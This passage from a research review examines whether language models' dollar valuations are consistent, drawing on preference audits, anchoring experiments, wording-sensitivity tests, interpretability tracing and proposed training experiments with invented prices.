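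The researchers first ran a joint test of whether any one set of item values could explain all the average answers for one user. They gave each item whatever value fitted best, so a wrong assumption about how much an hour of flying or an extra star is worth could not cause a failure. They then simulated how much misfit random variation alone would cause. Five models failed the test for all nine users, and Qwen 3.6 27B failed it for four.

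Qwen's better result probably does not reflect more consistent answers, because its average misfit was the largest of the six for both flights and hotels. A real disagreement is harder to detect when answers vary more from call to call.

The next table shows how often each model failed the two conditions by more than random variation would explain. The last column counts cases where the model's answers to the item questions and to the pair question clearly favoured different offers.

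| Model | Path condition failed | Item condition failed | Preferred offer reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 69% | 85% | 13% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 53% | 77% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 39% | 83% | 2% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 40% | 65% | 4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55% | 88% | 10% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 6% | 42% | 2% |

Item and pair questions disagreed in 211 of 288 comparisons across the six models, but the preferred offer reversed in only 19. The true number may be higher, because Ford and colleagues counted a reversal only when both estimates were clearly different from zero.

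The contrast is sharpest for hotels, where the misfit averaged 19% to 45% of the listed prices, compared with 2% to 6% for flights and apartments. Yet only one of the 72 hotel comparisons reversed. The hotel offers ranged from half a star to five stars and from $100 to $1,000 a night, so in many pairs one offer was clearly better, however badly the model estimated the difference.

Ford and colleagues also divided four large differences, such as a much shorter flight, into smaller and smaller steps. In every model, adding up eight or sixteen steps gave a larger average error than adding up two. For GPT-OSS 120B, the error grew from 8% of the average price with two steps to 36% with sixteen. One possible reason is rounding. If a model outputs $10 for any small improvement, sixteen of them add up to $160, whatever the whole difference is worth.

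### Why the amounts might disagree

If the model tied its ranking only loosely to a money scale, as people did in the experiments on coherent arbitrariness, we would expect the order of offers to stay mostly stable while the dollar amounts varied. Each type of question could then set a different scale without often changing which offer ranks higher.

Recalled prices are one possible source of the scale. The item question for a five-star room resembles a request for the usual price of such a room, and a model's training text contains many such prices. The pair question supplies its own prices and asks for an adjustment. In an invented example, a model recalls typical rates of $60 for a half-star room and $350 for a five-star one, a gap of $290. If the prompt lists the rooms at $100 and $1,000, keeping that gap requires the answer −$610, which lowers the five-star room to $390. If the model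 instead treated $500 as a more believable price for a luxury room, it would answer −$500 and fail the item condition by $110.

The audit did not test this explanation, and others are possible. The listed prices in the pair question may act as anchors. If a user wants to stay within a reasonable budget, their maximum price may reflect that budget more than the apartment's value, which would break the assumption that price simply subtracts from value. The fit also had fewer values to adjust for hotels, which had only three items, than for flights, which had 19.

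A researcher could test for recall by separately asking each model what every item usually costs, then checking whether its answers to the item questions follow those prices. If recalled prices cause the disagreement between rankings and dollar amounts, that disagreement should also be smaller for invented goods, which have no usual price.

The audit rules out the simple explanation that these models answered both kinds of question by looking up one stored value per item and subtracting the listed prices. If they recalled prices, they used them differently depending on the question.

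### Stated trade-offs in medical decisions

What models state and what they choose also differ when no dollars are involved. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026), Yamin, Tang and colleagues studied how models weigh a missed disease against a false alarm. If missing a disease is ten times as bad as a false alarm, a doctor who must decide either way should diagnose it whenever its probability exceeds 1 in 11. A doctor who claims to follow that ratio but diagnoses only when the probability exceeds 1 in 3 is acting as if a missed disease were twice as bad.

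The researchers asked each model for the probability that a patient was ill and, separately, whether to diagnose the illness, rule it out or defer. They also asked what relative costs it would use. The table shows how often each model's decisions matched the ones implied by its stated costs, and the ones implied by costs inferred from the decisions themselves.

| Model | Match with stated costs | Match with inferred costs |
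|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 82% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 75% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 61% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41% | 73% |

The comparison favors the inferred costs, since the researchers chose them to fit the decisions. But the stated costs matched the decisions poorly even without that comparison. Random guessing among the three possible decisions would match a third of the time, more often than the stated costs of GPT-5 with minimal reasoning did.

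The models' stated answers usually gave a missed disease more relative weight than their decisions implied. Those answers may repeat an emphasis in medical writing, which often stresses the danger of missing a diagnosis, but Yamin and colleagues did not look for the source. Their result is still a reason to be cautious about asking models for prices directly, because a model's description of its trade-offs can be a poor guide to the trade-offs it makes.

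### Comparison with people

People's rankings and dollar amounts can also disagree. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people often choose one of two gambles but put a higher price on the other, which is like a reversal between pair and item questions. The dollar amounts people give can also depend heavily on the question. In Winegar and Sunstein's privacy survey, willingness to pay and willingness to accept differed 16-fold.

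Human rankings are more consistent. Ford and colleagues cite research showing that people's preference cycles mostly involve options they value almost equally, and that serious inconsistencies are rare once researchers allow for random error. Wasson and colleagues cite similar findings for moral judgments. They also note that the order of the options affects people's moral choices, and that nobody has settled whether this effect is larger in language models.

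Models may have less random error, as GPT-5.4 did in the life-story survey, but that does not make their answers consistent. Asking a model the same question many times averages out random error, though it does not remove the kind of inconsistency Ford and colleagues found, where two questions about the same hotel room had different average answers.

Their study included no human respondents, so it cannot show whether the models are less consistent than the people they stand in for. Ford and colleagues propose putting both kinds of question to the people whose preferences the prompts describe. The answers would show which kind comes closer to what people say they would pay, and whether people contradict themselves on the same comparisons as the models.

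## Effects of numbers in the prompt and of changes inside the model

Consistency audits compare a model's answers to different questions, but they can't show what caused those answers. Experiments come closer by changing one thing, such as a number in the prompt, the wording of the question or the model's internal activity, and measuring how much the answer changes.

### Anchors in the prompt

Lou and Sun (2024), in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo on 62 questions from a forecasting game. One question asked for Tesla's share price the following Tuesday. The control prompt gave the price from a week earlier, $334.34. A second version also gave that day's low, $326.00, and a third gave the control price and that day's high, $343.55. Each model answered every version 30 times.

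In all but 11 of 162 comparisons, the answers differed in the same direction as the added numbers. On one question, where the added numbers were 600 apart, the answers were about 123 apart for GPT-4, 317 for GPT-4o and 399 for GPT-3.5. Telling the models to ignore the added numbers or to reason step by step did not eliminate the effect. Some movement was reasonable, though, because a recent high or low is evidence about a share price.

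When the control prompt gave GPT-4 and GPT-4o only the relevant fact, the models repeated almost exactly the same number 30 times in 78 of 108 sets of answers. A sharp peak in a model's answers can therefore come from a number in the prompt, so anyone looking for peaks at published prices should keep other numbers out of the prompt.

In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) had models bargain with copies of themselves over 161 products from an online marketplace. In one condition, they told the seller to open with an offer above its target price. In another, they also warned the buyer about this tactic. Each condition had 322 negotiations. The table converts the average results into prices for an invented product, with a target price of $100 for the buyer and $200 for the seller.

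| Model | No instruction | High opening offer | High offer, buyer warned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | $173 | $199 | $195 |
| GPT-4 | $156 | $194 | $185 |
| Llama 3 70B | $141 | $185 | $171 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | $169 | $197 | $183 |

The high opening offer raised the price by $26 to $44, and the warning undid only part of the increase. The effect was smaller when o1 and QwQ, two models trained to reason at length, played the buyer. The results may overstate how far the offer changed the buyer's judgement, because a seller who starts higher and concedes at the usual rate also ends higher. They also provide little evidence about stored prices, since the prompts supplied the target prices.

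### Using anchors to test for recall

To compare anchoring across goods, a researcher needs a measure that works for both small and large amounts. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) defines one:

index = [ln(answer with high anchor) − ln(answer with low anchor)] / [ln(high anchor) − ln(low anchor)]

An index of 0 means the anchor has no effect, and an index of 1 means the answer rises in proportion to the anchor. In an invented example, a model values preventing a death at $9 million with an anchor of $1 million and at $11 million with an anchor of $100 million. The index is ln(11/9) / ln(100), or about 0.04. The same model values avoiding a week of noise from a neighbour's renovation at $50 with an anchor of $10 and at $500 with an anchor of $1,000, which gives an index of 0.5.

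An anchor should move an amount that the model generates without a stored price more than it would move a strongly stored reference price. The low index for the death and the high one for the noise would therefore fit recall of an official value for the death. A researcher could test this by measuring the index for several dozen goods and checking whether it is lower for those whose published prices the model is better able to state.

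The anchor should be irrelevant, such as a raffle ticket number, because a sensible respondent might adjust towards a relevant one, such as another government's valuation. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation* measures the index with both kinds of anchor and subtracts one result from the other. The difference shows how well a model distinguishes evidence from noise.

The anchoring test measures how firmly a model holds a number, so resistance does not prove that the number is a published one. Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, summarise an earlier experiment by two of them on how confidence affects anchoring. Models with low confidence remained susceptible even when their answers were accurate, but confident models could resist an anchor even when they were wrong. A model that firmly misremembers the Department of Transportation's $14.2 million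 as $12.4 million would therefore resist too, and so might one that reliably calculates the same amount from wages and risks.

A model that has stored several official values could also appear to have none. A low anchor might lead it to state EPA's $7.4 million, and a high one the Department of Transportation's $14.2 million. A researcher can check for this by looking at the individual answers. If they jump between published figures, the anchor probably changes which stored value the model recalls, but if they spread smoothly over the range, it probably shifts an estimate.

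Anchors can also help detect a value ordering. If a model has an ordering but no stored scale, an anchor should raise or lower all its prices without changing their order, as it did for the students in *Coherent Arbitrariness*. If the model recalls a price for every good, the anchor should have little effect on their level or order.

### Wording edits and inferred prices

Changing a prompt can change a model's answer even when the change adds no numbers. *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (Mohammadi, 2024) studied this with choices between two flights, and a November 2026 version covers four recent open-weight models. In the main example, Flight A costs $200 and takes five hours, and Flight B costs $350 and takes two. Inserting four invisible characters after the question raised the probability that Meta's Muse Glimmer chose the cheaper flight from 0.438 to 0.531. For Google's Gemma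 4 12B, inserting five blank lines lowered that probability from 0.915 to 0.593.

When a prompt has several edits, the effect of each may depend on the others. Mohammadi divides the total effect among the edits with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory. Each edit's share is the average change in the answer when that edit is added, taken over every possible order of adding the edits one at a time. Mohammadi measures the answer in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "A" to the probability of "B".

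Suppose that replacing "Flight" with "Option" raises the log-odds by 0.4 on its own, putting both flights on one line raises them by 0.2 on its own, and the two edits together raise them by only 0.2. If the new word comes first, it adds 0.4 and the new layout then subtracts 0.2. If the layout comes first, it adds 0.2 and the word then adds nothing. An edit's Shapley value is its average effect across the two orders, which is 0.2 for the word and 0 for the layout, and the two values add up to the combined effect. The layout's value is 0 even though it raised the log-odds in one order and lowered them in the other, so Mohammadi also reports what each edit does alone and when added last.

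Mohammadi tested all 2,048 combinations of ten harmless edits and a $150 change in Flight A's price on 16 versions of the flight question. For both Qwen 3.8 27B and Muse Glimmer, the edits together received more credit than the price change in half of the versions. For the two Gemma models, the price change received more credit than the edits together in three quarters of the versions.

Changes in wording can even reverse a finding. In the original question, writing "costs only $200" made Muse Glimmer more likely to choose the cheaper flight. But across all 1,024 combinations of the ten edits, "only" lowered that probability 429 times, raised it 347 times and left it unchanged 248 times.

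These Shapley values are shares of log-odds, not dollars. Mohammadi calculated willingness to pay separately. For each combination of edits, hefitted a regression to the 16 versions and divided the coefficient on travel time by the coefficient on price. The table shows the value of saving an hour. Its last column uses the original wording plus a description of the user as a budget-conscious consumer who compares prices.

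| Model | Original wording | Range over 1,024 wordings | Budget-conscious user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | $55 | $50 to $65 | $31 |
| Muse Glimmer | $61 | $47 to $86 | $46 |
| Gemma 4 31B | $51 | $44 to $57 | $25 |
| Gemma 4 12B | $51 | $45 to $60 | $25 |

For three of the models, no change of wording moved the dollar value by more than a fifth. The dollar values are steadier than the log-odds results suggest because an edit that favours "A" in every version, or weakens the effects of price and time equally, does not change the ratio of those effects. If one of these models gave a value three times a published price, harmless rewording would be a poor explanation, but it could account for a gap of 15%.

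The values are also close to $50 an hour, which is the $150 difference in fares divided by the three-hour difference in travel time. Mohammadi points out that this result does not follow from the arithmetic alone, but a model that treated the two differences as equally important would produce it without any stored price for an hour. Changing the fares would test this explanation, as changing the tolls did for GPT-4o in Yan and colleagues' driving experiment.

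Mohammadi also divided the credit for each answer among the words of the prompt, starting from a version with every word blanked out. In the median flight question, the share of credit that went to prices and travel times ranged from 8.6% in Muse Glimmer to 37.7% in Gemma 4 31B. In Muse Glimmer's answer to the main example, the most influential piece was the letter "B" in the instruction to answer "A or B". These shares depend on how the prompt is split up and on the blanked-out starting point, which is unnatural. All four models chose the better flight whenever one was clearly better, so the shares do not mean that the models ignored the flights.

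### Tracing an anchor through a model

Owusu and colleagues looked for the parts of a model that carry an anchor's influence. They used 100 factual questions with nine numerical options each. Before each question, they put a sentence about a slot machine that contained either an irrelevant number (the anchor) or, in the control version, a string of Xs. In one question, the true answer was 27 days and the anchors were 15 and 49.

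They tested two Qwen and two Llama models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The effect was largest for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whose average answer moved down 14% of the range of options with a low anchor and up 20% with a high one. In the 27-day question, shifts of that size would be about five and seven days. For the base Llama-3.1-8B model, the shifts were only about 4%.

Researchers usually test whether a component matters with activation patching. They run the model on two prompts that differ in one detail, copy the component's activity from one run into the other, and see how the answer changes. Doing this for every connection between components would take too long, so Owusu and colleagues used a shortcut called attribution patching. It multiplies the difference in a component's activity between the two runs by how sensitive the answer is to small changes in that activity.

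For example, suppose that a component's activity rises from 2.0 to 2.5 when the anchor appears, and that each extra unit of activity lowers the correct option's score relative to the anchor option's by 0.8. The estimated effect is 0.5 × −0.8 = −0.4, so the component shifts the model toward the anchor option. This is an approximation because the effect of each extra unit can change as the activity changes.

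Owusu and colleagues therefore checked the estimates by intervening in the model. They kept the highest-ranked connections as they were in the control run and gave all the others their activity from the anchored run. If the score is 3 in the control run and 1 in the anchored run, and the kept connections raise it to 2.8, they recover 90% of the gap. Averaged over sets of different sizes, the best method for ranking connections recovered 92% to 97% of the gap, while methods that ranked whole components recovered 36% to 71%. The influence of an anchor is therefore easier to locate in the connections between components than in individual components.

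The connections involved were much the same for low and high anchors. About two thirds of the top 5% for one were also in the top 5% for the other, and a set found with low anchors worked almost as well for high ones. Sets transferred less reliably between a basic model and the version trained to follow instructions. In the basic Qwen model with low anchors, the model's own top 5% recovered 92% of the gap, but the top 5% from the instruction-trained version recovered only 29%.

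These were multiple-choice questions about facts, answered by small models from 2024, so the same connections may not matter when a current model writes a dollar amount. Researchers could still use the method to study prices by finding and blocking the connections through which an anchor affects a valuation. If the answer then returned to a published figure, the model had probably stored that figure and the anchor had displaced it.

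### Moral and economic value inside models

A dollar answer may also mix different kinds of value. *Value Entanglement* found that some models conflate moral with economic value. It separated the two by placing the same background objects in good and bad stories. Its 68 test sentences combine 17 actions with objects at four price levels. In one, the narrator donates a kidney and notices a $25 Casio watch on the nurse's wrist. In another version, the watch is a $7,500 Omega. Other sentences put clocks next to someone selling fake cancer medicine.

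People's moral ratings of the sentences had almost no correlation with the objects' retail prices. So if a model's ratings of economic value follow those prices, they should have almost no correlation with the moral ratings either.

| Model | Correlation of economic ratings with moral ratings | Correlation of economic ratings with retail price |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.28 | 0.76 |
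| Qwen3 235B | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.14 | 0.81 |

Qwen2.5 7B's economic ratings followed the morality of the story more closely than the price of the object. The models' moral ratings, however, hardly varied with price and closely matched people's ratings.

Part of the correlation could come from the task, because the models rated whole sentences and some may have rated the deed along with the watch. The researchers also used retail prices as the standard for economic value instead of asking people to rate it, so the experiment cannot show whether a good or bad story would affect people's ratings too.

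The researchers averaged each open model's internal activity over 48 sentences about good actions and over 48 about bad ones, then subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a direction in the model's activity that represents moral value. They found an economic direction in the same way, using pairs such as a Fabergé egg and a plastic Easter egg. A sentence's position along each direction is its internal score for that kind of value.

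The correlation between the two internal scores changed sign between layers. In early layers of Qwen2.5 7B, sentences that scored higher on morality also tended to score higher on economic value, with a correlation of 0.37. In a middle layer, the correlation was −0.80. Two other models showed a similar reversal. A researcher who examined a single layer could conclude that moral value raises economic value or that it lowers it, depending on the layer.

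The researchers then reversed the moral direction while the model was rating economic value. At the most effective of many layers, the correlation between Qwen2.5 7B's ratings and retail prices rose from 0.20 to 0.55, though picking the best layer favours a high figure. Two other models also improved. Ratings of unrelated properties, such as the size of animals, did not change. This is causal evidence that moral information interferes with economic judgements in these models. Removing the direction had not worked reliably, and the researchers could not explain why.

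Such mixing would make it hard to interpret a dollar answer as a moral weight. A worse harm should be worth more to prevent, but entangled models rated objects as worth less when they appeared in a story about a harm. If a question described a data leak as a betrayal, the moral tone could lower the answer, as it lowered the ratings of objects, or raise it by making the harm seem worse. Researchers should therefore ask for each price in both neutral and moral language and compare the answers.

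The intervention could also help test for recall. A researcher could reverse the moral direction while a model puts a price on a death, and again while it chooses between outcomes that don't involve money. If the choices changed but the price stayed at $14.2 million, the price would depend on something other than the moral information that guides the choices, most likely a stored figure.

### Training a model on an invented price

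The strongest causal test would be to add prices to the training text and measure what changes. A researcher would choose two harms that a model treats as about equally bad, such as a night of sleep lost to roadworks and a day without hot water, and invent an agency that prices them. One copy of the model would be trained on documents that price the lost sleep at $900 and the day without hot water at $90, and a second copy on the same documents with the two amounts swapped. Any systematic difference between the copies would then come from the prices rather than from training on text about roadworks or agencies.

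The documents should include notices, news stories and lecture notes, because real official prices appear in many kinds of text. They should give the amounts without arguing that either harm is serious, since such an argument could itself change the model's choices. The researcher would need many pairs of harms so that the result did not depend on one odd example.

Each copy would then answer several kinds of question, in separate conversations.

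| Where the two copies differ | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | The model did not learn the prices |
| Only when asked for the agency's figures | The model stored the prices but does not use them in valuations |
| Also when asked what avoiding each harm is worth | The model repeats or adjusts the stored prices |
| Also in choices that mention no money | The prices have influenced the model's value ordering |

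The logarithmic index for anchors can also measure how much the amounts in the training documents affect stated prices, with those amounts replacing the anchors in the formula. If the copy trained on the $900 documents values avoiding the lost sleep at $600 and the copy trained on the $90 documents values it at $150, the index is ln(600/150) / ln(900/90), or about 0.6. An index near 1, with no difference in the copies' choices, would be the clearest sign that a dollar answer repeats a price from training text and doesn't reflect priorities.

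The researcher should also ask about harms that the documents leave out. If both copies assign these harms higher dollar values than the original model did, training has raised the model's valuations in general. Finding no change in the non-monetary choices would be less conclusive than finding one, because a figure added late in training may be less connected to the rest of what the model has learned than one that appeared throughout training.

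Editing a stored figure is an alternative that takes fewer resources. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng and colleagues changed individual facts in a model by altering its parameters directly. A researcher could try to change EPA's $7.4 million to $74 million in the same way, confirm that the model outputs the new figure, and ask it to value preventing a death. A tenfold increase in the valuation would show that it depended on the stored figure. The researcher would then have the model repeat its choices between preventing deaths and preventing injuries, to see whether the edit had changed those too.
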